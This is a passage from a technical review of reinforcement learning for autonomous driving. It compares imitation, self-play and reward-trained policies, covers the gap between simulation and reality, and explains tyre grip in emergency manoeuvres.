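| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than the better imitation method and 40% fewer than training on reward alone. Over all scenes, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than BC-SAC. BC-SAC also covered less ground than either imitation method, which gave it fewer chances to fail. In a smaller experiment, adding a modest reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance and reduced safety only a little.

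These tests used log replay, so the other road users did not react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of MGAIL. In 15 of the BC-SAC failures and 6 of the MGAIL failures, another road user ran into the car after it had departed from the human's recorded drive. Real drivers would have avoided some of these collisions, so the advantage of BC-SAC may be larger than the table shows. But a car that slows down unexpectedly can also cause a rear-end crash on a real road, and log replay can't distinguish such crashes from those that real drivers would have avoided. Another seven BC-SAC failures, but no MGAIL failures, came from straying into the wrong lane or merging badly. The sample is small, but it looks as if the reward weakened some habits that pure imitation had preserved.

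### Self-play that people can predict

A policy can also learn mostly through self-play, with human data used to keep its driving close to that of people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* that self-play gives cars no reason to prefer one side of the road. Copies of a policy may also drive closer together than human reaction times allow.

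Their method, human-regularised PPO, first fits a behaviour-cloning policy τ to 200 nine-second scenes, or 30 minutes of driving. It then trains a new policy π by self-play and minimises:

(1 − λ) × PPO loss + λ × D(τ‖π), where D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's action probabilities are from τ's. Suppose that in some state τ brakes gently 80% of the time and keeps its speed the other 20%. If π does each half the time, D is 0.19. If π brakes only 10% of the time, D is 1.36. The reward itself is just 1 point for reaching the goal, and a car that crashes disappears from the scene.

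In 10,000 unseen scenes with replayed human traffic, cars trained with the human term collided in 14.7% of runs and cars trained without it in 27.3%. When copies of the same policy drove all the cars, the difference was much smaller, 6.4% against 8.9%. (The 93% success rate and 3% collision rate in the study's abstract come from the training scenes, with copies driving all the cars.) The cloned policy τ on its own collided with the replayed humans about as often, in 14.4% of runs, but it reached only 44% of its goals, compared with 76% for the combined method. The half-hour of recordings therefore seems to have helped the cars avoid collisions with human traffic, while self-play seems to have helped them reach more of their goals.

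These policies had only 140 million steps of self-play, because the simulator was slow. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with 20 billion steps, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. They compared it with SMART, an imitation model that also received closed-loop fine-tuning. These are the results with replayed human traffic:

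| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human term | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human term | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human term | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

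Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data hardly helped. But the share of drives that reached the goal without a collision or road departure stayed at about 97%, partly because the cars left the road more often.

The severity of the collisions is a better argument for the human data. Without the human term, there were 213 at-fault collisions, and about 50 of them (23%) changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely. With it, there were 62, and only about one (2%) was that severe.

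The cars with human data also drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for pure self-play. They kept longer gaps and yielded more. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the self-play cars' faster driving to discounting. A designer could correct this in the reward instead, but by their count Gigaflow needed nine separately tuned reward terms to drive naturally and cautiously.

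The method is not yet reliable in difficult interactions. At-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8% on the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, though some were almost unavoidable because a replayed car cut in abruptly. Cornelisse and colleagues also leave open whether success with replayed and scripted drivers carries over to real ones.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, tie self-play to a much larger model of human driving, which sees the whole scene and predicts what each road user will do next. The policy earns:

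r = task reward + α log π_ref(a|s)

Here π_ref(a|s) is the probability the human model assigns to the policy's action. The penalty is 0.69α for an action with a probability of 50% and 4.6α for one with a probability of 1%. The policy therefore gets feedback on how humanlike its driving is at every step, even in situations that nobody recorded.

In SPACeR, Chang and colleagues also penalise divergence between the policy and the human model, but in the opposite direction, D(π‖π_ref). The difference could matter in an emergency. Suppose the human model gives a hard swerve a probability of one in a million, and the policy swerves 99% of the time. The divergence used in human-regularised PPO is then 4.6, while SPACeR's is 13.6. If SPACeR's penalty is weighted too heavily, the policy may learn not to make an unusual swerve that would have prevented a crash.

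On Waymo's benchmark for realistic traffic, SPACeR scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain PPO and 0.766 for the best imitation model. SPACeR simulated about nine times as many scenes per second as the imitation models. Chang and colleagues mainly intend it to simulate traffic for testing other driving systems, where speed matters a great deal. A more realistic model is not always safer. In the 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART had the highest realism score but caused more collisions than a policy trained by self-play with half an hour of human data.

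### Reward after imitation

Many developers already have a large model trained on recordings and want to know whether some reinforcement learning at the end improves it. Nvidia's Alpamayo models take camera images and produce a path for the car and a short written explanation of the decision. Their basic training is imitation. One part learns to reproduce reference explanations and the other learns to reproduce recorded actions, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) adds reinforcement learning as a later stage.

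NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that this stage helps. Closed-loop reinforcement learning improved the driving of Alpamayo 2 Edge, a small model meant to run inside the car, by 48.9% over the best version without it. This figure measures overall driving performance in simulation, so it doesn't mean collisions fell by half.

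The results for the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super are weaker evidence about reward. NVIDIA reports a score of 1.50 ± 0.13 in its AlpaSim simulator, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, but the ranges overlap and the two models differ in more than their reinforcement learning.

KE:SAI's open recipe of November 2026 shows that a driving model can be competitive without fine-tuning by reward. Its network has 68 million parameters, learns in a day on eight graphics processors, and scores higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. It learns entirely by imitation, from about 1,800 hours of public recordings and without any closed-loop fine-tuning, so the result is not evidence against using human data. It also does not show what reward would add to the same network. Alpamayo 1 had 80,000 hours of recordings, so the result suggests that careful imitation can matter more than the amount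 of data.

Starting from imitation may also limit how well a policy performs. On the nuPlan val14 benchmark with reactive traffic, Wu and colleagues list PlannerRFT, an imitation-trained planner refined by reward, at 84.5 points, almost ten below their own self-play policy. However, the benchmark favours self-play in one respect, because the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model and a policy therefore gains little from behaving as human drivers expect.

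### Driving without human trajectories

DriveZero, which the carmaker Xiaomi published in September 2026, uses no human trajectories as training targets. PPO first trains a privileged teacher, a policy that receives the exact positions of everything around the car. A second network, which receives only camera images, then learns to copy the teacher's paths.

The system still depends on human driving in another way, because its 922,703 training scenes come from recordings and each goal is a place that the recorded driver reached a few seconds later. Gigaflow uses random starting points and destinations instead of recorded ones.

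When a policy has no human drivers to copy, its reward has to define good driving in more detail. At each step, Xiaomi's researchers multiply six scores between 0 and 1, which cover lane crossing, distance from the lane centre, closeness to the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. If the time-to-collision score is 0.2 and the others are perfect, the product is 0.2, whereas the average would be 0.87, so a smooth ride in the middle of the lane can't make up for tailgating. They also penalise collisions and leaving the road, and add a bonus for reaching the goal.

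The teacher scored higher on nuPlan than the recorded human drives:

| nuPlan test set, replayed traffic | DriveZero's teacher | Recorded human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Val14 | 95.2 | 93.5 |
| Test14-hard | 90.0 | 86.0 |
| Test14-random | 94.5 | 94.0 |

With reactive traffic the lead on Val14 grows to 14 points, probably because a replayed human drive can't adapt to it.

A higher nuPlan score doesn't necessarily mean safer driving, because progress and comfort also count. On the NAVSIM benchmark, human drivers scored 100 for avoiding collisions and 87.5 for progress. DriveZero's teacher scored 99.8 and 91.5, and its best camera-based version scored 99.2 and 92.5. DriveZero therefore outscored the human drivers by making more progress, although it collided slightly more often. Xiaomi's researchers show scenes in which the human hesitates on a clear road and DriveZero drives on. Some of that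 hesitation was surely unnecessary, but a driver may also have noticed something missing from the simulation.

Red lights are a clearer case where the recorded drivers did better. Neither the nuPlan score nor the teacher's reward penalises running one. In a separate, smaller experiment, the Xiaomi team looked at scenes where the human had obeyed the light and found that the policy ran it in 3.9% of them. Adding a penalty cut this to 2.0% but lowered all six nuPlan scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points. On Val14 with replayed traffic, the drop equals most of the teacher's lead over the human. A policy that imitates people learns much of this rule without anyone having to specify it.

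Another experiment by the Xiaomi team compares human paths with the teacher's machine-generated paths for training the camera network. The network scored 93.9 on NAVSIM with human paths and slightly lower, 93.6, with the teacher's paths for the same scenes. The teacher's paths gave a better result than the human ones, 94.4, only when the teacher also drove each scene towards destinations that the human had not chosen. Its advantage here was that it could supply more than one path per scene, whereas a recording shows only the route that the driver took.

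*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports less favourable results for driving without human examples. Its camera-based system matched the best imitation planners in ordinary scenes, but those planners made better progress.

A policy can learn to drive well in simulation without copying anyone. This matters most for emergencies, where a policy can learn little from typical recorded drivers, although skilled drivers can deliberately demonstrate some manoeuvres, such as catching a skid. For everyday driving, collecting half an hour of recordings takes so much less work than tuning a reward by hand that leaving them out seems hard to justify, unless the aim is to find out what a policy can learn from reward alone. Xiaomi has put the teacher policy on a small fleet of real cars, again without human paths as targets. It turned self-play on for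 those cars because scripted and replayed traffic does not respond to the car as real drivers do, even though self-play had made almost no difference on nuPlan.

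## Why do policies that avoid crashes in simulation fail in the real world?

A policy can learn manoeuvres that work only because the simulator is wrong, as the early Tartu cars did when they took sharp bends at impossible speeds. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the differences between simulator and reality from the performance gap, which is the difference in a policy's returns between the two. A perfect simulator is impossible to build, but it isn't necessary if the policy tolerates the simulator's errors. A policy that crashes equally often in simulation and reality has no performance gap, so a small gap isn't evidence of safety.

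### How the differences cause crashes

Suppose a simulated car approaches a stopped lorry at 15 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 14 metres to stop. A reward for progress favours late braking, so the policy might learn to brake fully 15 metres from the lorry and stop with a metre to spare. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones, the car travels another 3 metres before it slows down and hits the lorry at about 21 km/h. On a wet road where the tyres allow only 5 m/s², the car would hit it at about 31 km/h even without the delay. If the policy's output is a brake force, a van that weighs a third more than its simulated version also needs a third more distance to stop.

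The policy chooses a new action at every step, so it can often correct such errors. If it was braking gently, it can brake harder when the gap closes faster than expected. A car that is already braking at full force can't brake any harder, so an error that is harmless in ordinary driving can cause a crash in an emergency.

Delay also affects steering. The policy corrects for a position that the car has already left, overshoots and corrects again. In *MILER*, a study of driving on rough ground, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) write that designers can often neglect the mismatch at parking speed but that it can cause severe instability at higher speeds. Batteries are another source of error. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a battery's voltage drops under load, so a robot's motors may deliver less torque than the simulated ones when the robot accelerates hardest.

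Perception errors also cause failures. A simulator can give the policy the exact position of every object, but a real car has to estimate positions from sensor data. Noise makes these estimates fluctuate, which can make the policy steer and brake erratically. A missed object is more dangerous, because nothing in the policy's input would then make it brake. A policy that works directly from camera images may also learn to recognise a pillar by the simulator's flat lighting and clean textures, and then fail to recognise a real one.

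Simulated people behave more simply than real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators usually give them fixed patterns of movement and basic reactions, which a policy can exploit. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that pulls out in front of them, pulling out is safe in training, but a real driver who is looking at a phone may not brake.

Some policies fail because the roads differ from those they were trained on, not because of sensors, physics or people. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in one CARLA town, where it completed 57% of its test routes. In four other CARLA towns, it completed between 0% and 10%, even though it still had the simulator's perfect sensors and physics.

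### Which differences matter most

Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, measured the effects of several of these errors. They trained a drone in a simulator with no noise or delays. It flew at up to 2 m/s through a square 40 metres wide, among 300 to 400 stationary obstacles and up to 120 moving ones. They then added one error at a time and recorded how often the drone still reached its goal.

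Missed obstacles lowered the drone's success rate the most, by more than 5% when the simulated detector missed moving obstacles with a probability of 30%. Sensor noise, delays and a mismatch in how the drone responded to commands each lowered it by about 1% to 3%. All the errors together lowered it by more than 10%, and by more than 15% in the densest surroundings.

This ranking probably doesn't carry over to cars. The input delay was at most 0.1 seconds, in which a drone at 2 m/s travels 20 centimetres but a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 metres. The ranking also depends on the size chosen for each error, although Xu and colleagues based the delays on measurements and the 30% on a cautious estimate of their detector's failure rate.

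A policy that chooses commands too rarely also reacts late. With moving obstacles, the finished NavRL++ policy succeeded in 88% of flights when it chose a new command 50 times a second, 82% at five times a second and 73% at twice a second.

### Measuring the machine or varying the simulator

System identification means measuring the real machine and setting the simulator to match. An engineer might command a sudden change of speed, record how the vehicle responds, and adjust the simulated delay and acceleration until the simulated response matches the recorded one. Another method fits a model to recordings of real driving and trains the policy in that model. Both methods take time on the real vehicle, and the results go out of date as tyres wear and loads change. A model fitted to gentle driving is also unreliable for predicting skids.

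Domain randomisation avoids the need for exact values by drawing a new friction, mass, delay or noise level for each simulated run, so the policy has to work with all of them. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their drone policy this way, with input delays of up to 0.1 seconds, command delays of up to 0.04 seconds and a controller gain up to 40% above or below normal. The drone took 1.12 seconds to reach a new speed at the lowest gain and 0.32 seconds at the highest.

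Randomisation can make a policy needlessly cautious. If the brakes in the lorry example may respond anywhere between 0 and 0.2 seconds late, and the policy can't estimate the actual delay, it has to start braking 3 metres earlier every time. A policy with memory can do better by comparing its recent commands with the vehicle's response to estimate the delay.

The NavRL++ results partly fit this explanation. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two networks, one given only the current readings of its surroundings and the other also given two seconds of history. All the tests below include the random errors, and the percentages are averages over three obstacle densities.

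| Network | Success, stationary obstacles only | Success, with moving obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without memory, before fine-tuning | 99.3% | 86.4% |
| Without memory, after fine-tuning | 68.8% | 85.8% |
| With memory, before fine-tuning | 99.7% | 81.3% |
| With memory, after fine-tuning | 99.9% | 88.3% |

The network with memory improved where it had been weakest, but the one without memory got much worse, even though the tests contained the same kinds of error as its fine-tuning. Oddly, nearly all of that decline came in the easier surroundings without moving obstacles. Xu and colleagues don't explain this, and a lack of memory probably isn't the whole cause.

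Designers can also vary only the conditions they have thought of, and the random errors they add may be easier to handle than real ones. If the simulator drops each detection independently with a probability of 30%, an obstacle goes undetected for five readings in a row only about once in 400 times. A real detector that doesn't recognise a person in dark clothing may miss them throughout the approach.

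Xu and colleagues then tested the finished policy in a second simulator with different physics, sensor models and drone mass. With moving obstacles, it succeeded in 94%, 85% and 81% of flights at three increasing obstacle densities, compared with 68%, 65% and 50% for their older system. They also ran it on a real drone and a four-legged robot without further training, but gave no success rates for those runs.

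### Commands that any vehicle can follow

A designer can also change the policy's outputs so that fewer of the vehicle's characteristics matter. Suppose a policy has learned to steer a simulated car with a wheelbase of 2.875 metres round a bend with a radius of 20 metres by turning the front wheels about 8.2 degrees. A Ford E-Transit van has a wheelbase of 3.67 metres, so the same angle takes it round a circle with a radius of 25.5 metres, and after 10 metres it is half a metre outside the intended line.

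In Sim2Real-AD, the policy instead outputs the curvature κ of the path and the desired speed. A separate controller calculates the steering angle, arctan(Lκ), where L is the wheelbase, and adjusts the throttle and brake to reach the desired speed. Moving the policy to another vehicle requires measuring that vehicle and retuning the controller, which took Huang and colleagues about half an hour for the van, including ten minutes of test accelerations. However, the new outputs give the policy less control over the vehicle, and they lowered its success rate in the simulator from 57% to 37%, partly because the controller lags behind the requested speed.

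For MILER, Steinecker and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich trained a policy with PPO in a simulator with very simple vehicle physics. They considered it unsafe to send the policy's commands to a real vehicle because the simulator leaves out delays and friction. On the test track, the commands instead steer a simulated vehicle that starts where the real one stands, and an ordinary controller makes the real vehicle follow it as closely as possible. The onboard computer shifts and rotates the policy's sensor map to show the surroundings as they would appear from the simulated vehicle's position.

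The policy then never encounters the real vehicle's lag. The lag instead becomes a distance between the two vehicles, so the real one can hit a post that the simulated one has just missed. Steinecker and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the simulated vehicle to what the real ones can do. The policy sets how quickly acceleration and steering rate change, so it can't command an instant jump in either. The reward also penalises driving fast near obstacles. All these measures give up some of what the real vehicle could do in an emergency.

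The inputs are just as simple. MILER's map classifies the 60 by 60 metres around the vehicle as drivable, semi-drivable (such as tall grass), non-drivable or unknown. The simulator needs no realistic scenery, so Steinecker and colleagues could generate 3,800 training maps from random noise patterns. A separate network handles the real world's appearance by turning laser and camera data into the same kind of map. If that network labels a ditch as grass, the policy will drive into it.

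Two full-size vehicles drove 17.3 km without human intervention on a closed 3 km track with obstacles, hairpin bends and off-road stretches, at up to 33.6 km/h. This is a good result for such a crude simulator, but the distance is short. A system that required intervention once every 6 km on average would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of driving that far without any.

### A van in Wisconsin

Huang and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used a similar top-down map but built it from a single front camera. One network labels each pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and a geometric formula projects the labels onto flat ground. They compared this map with the simulator's exact map in 200 frames. The area that both maps marked as road was 35% of the area that either marked as road. For vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, this overlap was below 1%, mainly because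 the projection places them only roughly. They trained the policy on these flawed maps for another 500,000 steps so that it would adapt to them.

They applied the same procedure to three policies that differ in their reward. ChatScene-SAC has a hand-written reward. VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL also use models that compare images with descriptions of safe and dangerous scenes, though only during training. These are the figures from the end of training in the simulator, before the change of inputs and outputs and after it:

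| Policy | Collision rate, before | After | Distance per drive, before | After | Collisions per km, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatScene-SAC | 0.85 | 0.33 | 320 m | 72 m | 11.3 | 25.7 |
| VLM-RL | 0.46 | 0.40 | 237 m | 101 m | 8.9 | 17.6 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.27 | 0.30 | 236 m | 86 m | 9.7 | 22.4 |

Judged by collision rate alone, ChatScene-SAC became much safer, but its drives were less than a quarter as long and it had more than twice as many collisions per kilometre. (Dividing its average collision rate by its average distance gives lower figures, but they still rise, from 2.7 to 4.6 per km.) Huang and colleagues attribute most of the apparent gain to shorter, more cautious drives. Other failures can also lower the collision count by ending drives early. In 30 test drives, the adapted DriveVLM-RL policy succeeded 8 times, collided 9 times and ran a red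 light 13 times. Each red-light violation ended the drive, so it is unknown how many of those 13 drives would have ended in a crash had they continued.

The benefit of the adaptation is also hard to see in these tests. A DriveVLM-RL policy that received the camera-based map succeeded in 20% of drives without the adaptation and 27% with it, a difference of two drives in 30.

The van tests took place on one day in December 2025, with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a safety driver on board. Each policy made 20 attempts at each task.

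| Task | DriveVLM-RL successes | VLM-RL successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Following a car | 18 | 14 |
| Getting round a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stopping at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby | 15 | 2 |

The van succeeded far more often than the simulated car because its tasks were much easier, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the tests show that a policy trained in CARLA can drive a real van without real-world training data. They also suggest that the choice of reward still matters after transfer, since both policies used the same camera, map and controller.

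It is less clear what made the van stop for pedestrians. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded camera frames to the DriveVLM-RL policy, its desired speed was 32.4 km/h on clear frames and 30.0 km/h on frames where a detector had flagged a hazard at the stop sign. Neither command would have slowed the van, which was limited to 15 km/h. They caution that replaying single frames only approximates real driving, so the policy may have reacted more strongly on the road. But their published procedure includes a safety layer that brakes fully when an obstacle comes within a set radius. This layer can't explain the whole result, because VLM-RL used it too and still needed the safety driver in 16 of its 20 stop-sign attempts. The study doesn't report how often the layer intervened.

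Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the return that their policy earns in reality. One part of the formula subtracts 2Rδ/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and δ measures how much the simulated and real maps differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. With their γ of 0.98 and a δ of 0.02, this comes to 100R, the whole range from the worst possible return to the best, so the limit guarantees nothing. Yet a δ of 0.02 is so small that even the best possible classifier could tell simulated maps from real ones only 51% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%.

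### Scanned car parks

In their parking study, Li and colleagues made the simulator look like the real place instead of using an abstract map. They walked through car parks with a handheld laser scanner and camera, which takes 10 to 15 minutes for a garage with 100 spaces. They then used 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft coloured blobs fitted to the photographs, so that a computer can render it from new viewpoints.

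To test whether the images matter, researchers trained the same network in three simulators, keeping the vehicle model, cameras and controls as similar as possible. They then made 20 attempts with each version on a real car.

| Simulator | Success in simulation | Success on the real car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CARLA, with hand-built 3D models | 79.5% | 0 of 20 |
| Scanned scenes as a conventional 3D surface | 76.0% | 9 of 20 |
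| Scanned scenes with Gaussian splatting | 82.5% | 14 of 20 |

The simulated scores did not predict that one version would fail every time. The CARLA version had also never been trained in these car parks, while the other two had, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image quality. The difference between 9 and 14 successes could be partly due to chance.

Good images alone weren't enough. Li and colleagues also randomised image exposure and camera position during training. Without the camera variations, collisions rose from 11.5% to 27% of attempts, even in simulation.

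In the main test, the car made 100 real parking attempts, 20 in each of five places that the team had scanned. It parked successfully 71 times and collided 17 times. In the four ordinary car parks, it collided in 15% of attempts, compared with 11.5% in simulation. In the fifth place, a mechanical parking rack with about 10 centimetres of space on each side of the car, it collided in 25% of attempts, compared with 28.5% in simulation. The gap between simulation and reality is small, but a car that collides in about one attempt in six is far from safe enough to use. Li and colleagues attribute most of the remaining loss in performance to errors in how the real car carried out its commands, which the simulator doesn't fully model.

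Reconstruction limits training to places that somebody has scanned, as they were at the time of the scan. Li and colleagues could add parked cars to the scenes, but they leave fast-moving obstacles to future work. Rendering is also slow, at 53 small images per second in their simulator, whereas Gigaflow, which renders no images, runs more than a million steps per second.

### A teacher with perfect information

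*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, published in June 2026 by researchers from Mila in Montreal and other institutions, combines fast self-play with camera images. Its simulator, Gigapixel, draws cars and pedestrians as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips, and runs at 50,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. Even at that speed, learning directly from reward would take too long, because large camera networks are slow to run and reward provides little information per step.

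The researchers therefore started with a privileged teacher, as Xiaomi did for DriveZero, and trained it by self-play with PPO for 25 billion steps. The camera network, known as the student, then learned from it as follows:

1. Copies of the student drive all the cars in the simulator, using only the rendered images.
2. In each situation the students reach, the teacher takes over in a parallel copy of the simulator and drives on for a few seconds.
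3. The student's training target is the path that the teacher took.

Because the student does the driving, it also learns to recover from its own mistakes. In one comparison, a small camera network trained as the student reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than the same network trained directly on reward. That figure excludes the teacher's 25 billion steps, but each of those takes much less computation because the teacher is small and needs no images.

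A second stage adapts the student to real photographs. The researchers paired each photograph with a Gigapixel drawing of the same moment and trained the student's perception part to produce the same internal signals for both, while leaving the part that plans the path unchanged. On HUGSIM, a simulator built from real recordings, one version of the student scored 33.2 out of 100. It scored 18.5 when the internal signals did not have to match, and 15.8 when the planning part could also change.

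The best student scored 38.5 on HUGSIM, slightly above the 35.7 that the same network scored when trained to copy human drivers. In the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, the student scored 21.6 and the human-trained network scored 32.5. The researchers found that the human-trained network tended to drive fast and outrun the attackers, while the self-play student gave way and got stuck. Over the whole test, the student's collisions happened at 1.95 m/s on average, compared with 5.27 m/s for the human-trained network, so the student's lower score in the hardest scenes doesn't mean that it drove more dangerously.

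A student that copies a privileged teacher can fail to learn to slow down where a hazard may be hidden, which is a serious weakness in defensive driving. Suppose 100 streets each have a parked van, and a child is hidden behind one of them. The teacher is given the child's position, so it slows down only in that street. All 100 streets look the same to the student, and in 99 of them it is trained to keep driving. A policy trained by reward on camera images alone could have learned that slowing down for every van avoids crashes. The researchers acknowledge that the student can't always infer the teacher's extra information when something blocks the view. They also point out that the simple drawings leave out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting.

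Li and colleagues use privileged information in a way that avoids this problem. In their parking system, only the value function receives the simulator's exact maps. The policy learns from reward and camera images, and the value function is not needed after training.

### Training on the real machine

Training on the real vehicle removes the gap between simulation and reality, but the vehicle has to withstand crashes while it learns. This approach worked for a model car that Honda and colleagues let crash into soft walls. Steinecker and colleagues consider it unsuitable for safety-critical systems, and Li and colleagues add that such experiments often need a complicated set-up and a precise reset after every attempt.

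One compromise is to train a policy on crashes in simulation, then fine-tune it with a small amount of real driving. Huang and colleagues suggest adding a few real drives to the last stage of their training. That seems sensible, since engineers can measure a car's braking delay or a camera's typical errors without hitting anything. These drives provide much less information about rare emergencies, and a policy fine-tuned only on calm driving might lose some of its emergency skills.

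### How fast and how far

Little of this evidence comes from full-size vehicles, and none comes from a car in normal traffic at normal speed. The third column shows how far each vehicle travels during a 0.2-second delay at its top speed.

| Study | Top speed | Distance in 0.2 s | Real-world test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steinecker and colleagues | 33.6 km/h | 1.9 m | 17.3 km on a closed track, two vehicles |
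| Huang and colleagues | 15 km/h | 0.8 m | 60 attempts per policy, one van, one day |
| Li and colleagues | parking speed | not reported | 100 parking attempts, one car |
| Xu and colleagues | 7 km/h in most simulated tests | 0.4 m | drone and four-legged robot, no success rates |
| *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* | no vehicle | none | recorded and reconstructed camera scenes |

A vehicle would travel 2.8 metres during a 0.2-second delay at 50 km/h, and 6.7 metres at 120 km/h. Braking distance also increases with speed. A van that stops in about a metre from 15 km/h needs 12 metres from 50 km/h. A policy that transfers well at low speed could therefore still fail at a higher speed because of a delay that nobody noticed.

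Slow tests can hide such errors almost completely. *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026) describes a camera policy that steered a powered-wheelchair platform round obstacles in every real trial without further training. The platform's paths varied more from side to side than in simulation, and it started avoiding obstacles at different times. At 0.3 m/s, a platform travels only 6 centimetres during a timing error of 0.2 seconds.

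Steinecker and colleagues believe that theirs is the first full-size vehicle to exceed 30 km/h on unstructured ground using a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the strongest driving results have not been tested in the real world. *CLEAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a large driving model in the CARLA simulator, leaves the transfer to real cars for future work, and Sisask and colleagues describe driving in the real city of Tartu as a longer-term goal.

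## Can a car learn emergency manoeuvres at the limit of tyre grip?

A car that swerves hard round an obstacle may use all its tyres' grip, and the controller then has to deal with a skid as well as the obstacle. As *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) points out, avoiding the collision and keeping the car stable are then no longer separate requirements. The controller needs a path that clears the obstacle and that the car can follow without spinning.

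### How a tyre loses grip

A tyre produces sideways force only when it points slightly away from its direction of travel. The angle between the two is the slip angle. At small slip angles, the force grows in proportion to the angle. It peaks near the friction limit, then falls as the angle increases further and the tyre begins to slide. Ordinary driving stays at small slip angles, where turning the steering wheel further turns the car more sharply.

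Braking and accelerating draw on the same supply of grip. If F_x is the force along the tyre, F_y the sideways force, F_z the load on the tyre and μ the friction coefficient, then:

√(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μF_z

On a graph of F_x against F_y, this limit is a circle, called the friction circle. On a slippery road with μ = 0.4, a car can accelerate at no more than about 3.9 m/s² in any direction. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it has about 2.5 m/s² left for steering.

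The same limit explains why a car can swerve around an obstacle when it is too close to stop. At 70 km/h on that road, a car needs about 48 metres to stop. At full grip, it can move sideways by one lane (3.5 metres) in 1.3 seconds, while travelling 26 metres forward. A real swerve takes longer, because the sideways force takes time to build up and the car has to straighten out afterwards.

### Why stability control is not enough

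If the rear tyres pass their peak grip before the front tyres do, the car oversteers, meaning it rotates more than the driver intended. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, cite US crash records of more than 18,852 fatal accidents attributed to oversteer between 2011 and 2020.

Lee and Kong argue that electronic stability control can't recover a car that is already oversteering, because it can brake individual wheels and cut engine power but does not steer. Their claim is probably too strong for mild slides, since braking a front wheel that still grips helps turn the car back. In a severe slide, though, braking a tyre at its limit takes away some of the sideways force the car needs.

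Expert drivers recover by steering against the rotation (countersteering) and adjusting the throttle at the same time. They use the same two controls to hold a rear-wheel-drive car in a drift, which is a steady slide. More throttle leaves the rear tyres with less sideways force, so the car rotates more. More countersteering reduces the sideways force at the front, so the car rotates less. The balance is unstable, so the driver has to correct it constantly.

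A sliding tyre produces less force than one at peak grip, so a car that still has grip should usually stay near that peak rather than drift. Drifting is mainly useful once the car has started to slide. *Sim-to-Real Application of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous, Real Vehicle Drifting* (Tóth, Viharos and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an object that appears well inside the braking distance, where the swerve itself may make the car lose stability.

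### Racing as practice

A racing policy gets plenty of practice with sliding tyres, because the fastest way round a track uses all the available grip. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real 1:8-scale car on a 17-metre track. The reward at each step was simply the distance gained along the track, or −1 if the car left it.

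The learned policy's fastest lap took 5.56 seconds, against 5.64 for MPC and 5.85 for a human driver who had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship for radio-controlled cars. Over 20 laps, the policy averaged 5.77 seconds and MPC 5.80, a difference well within the variation between laps. MPC also strayed over the track edge less than half as much. The policy was therefore about as good as a carefully built MPC controller, which is an impressive result.

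Trained networks have a clear advantage in computing time. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) used a network with 170 inputs, two layers of 64 units and two outputs. Each decision takes about 15,000 multiplications and as many additions, which the onboard computer finished in 0.2 milliseconds. The MPC controller improved its plan about 12 times per decision and took 13.2 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels about 40 centimetres.

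The simplified tyre models that save computing time in model predictive control (MPC) are least accurate when the tyres slide, and this inaccuracy may matter more than the computing delay. Reinforcement learning can use a more detailed tyre model because training doesn't have to run in real time.

### Race to Recovery

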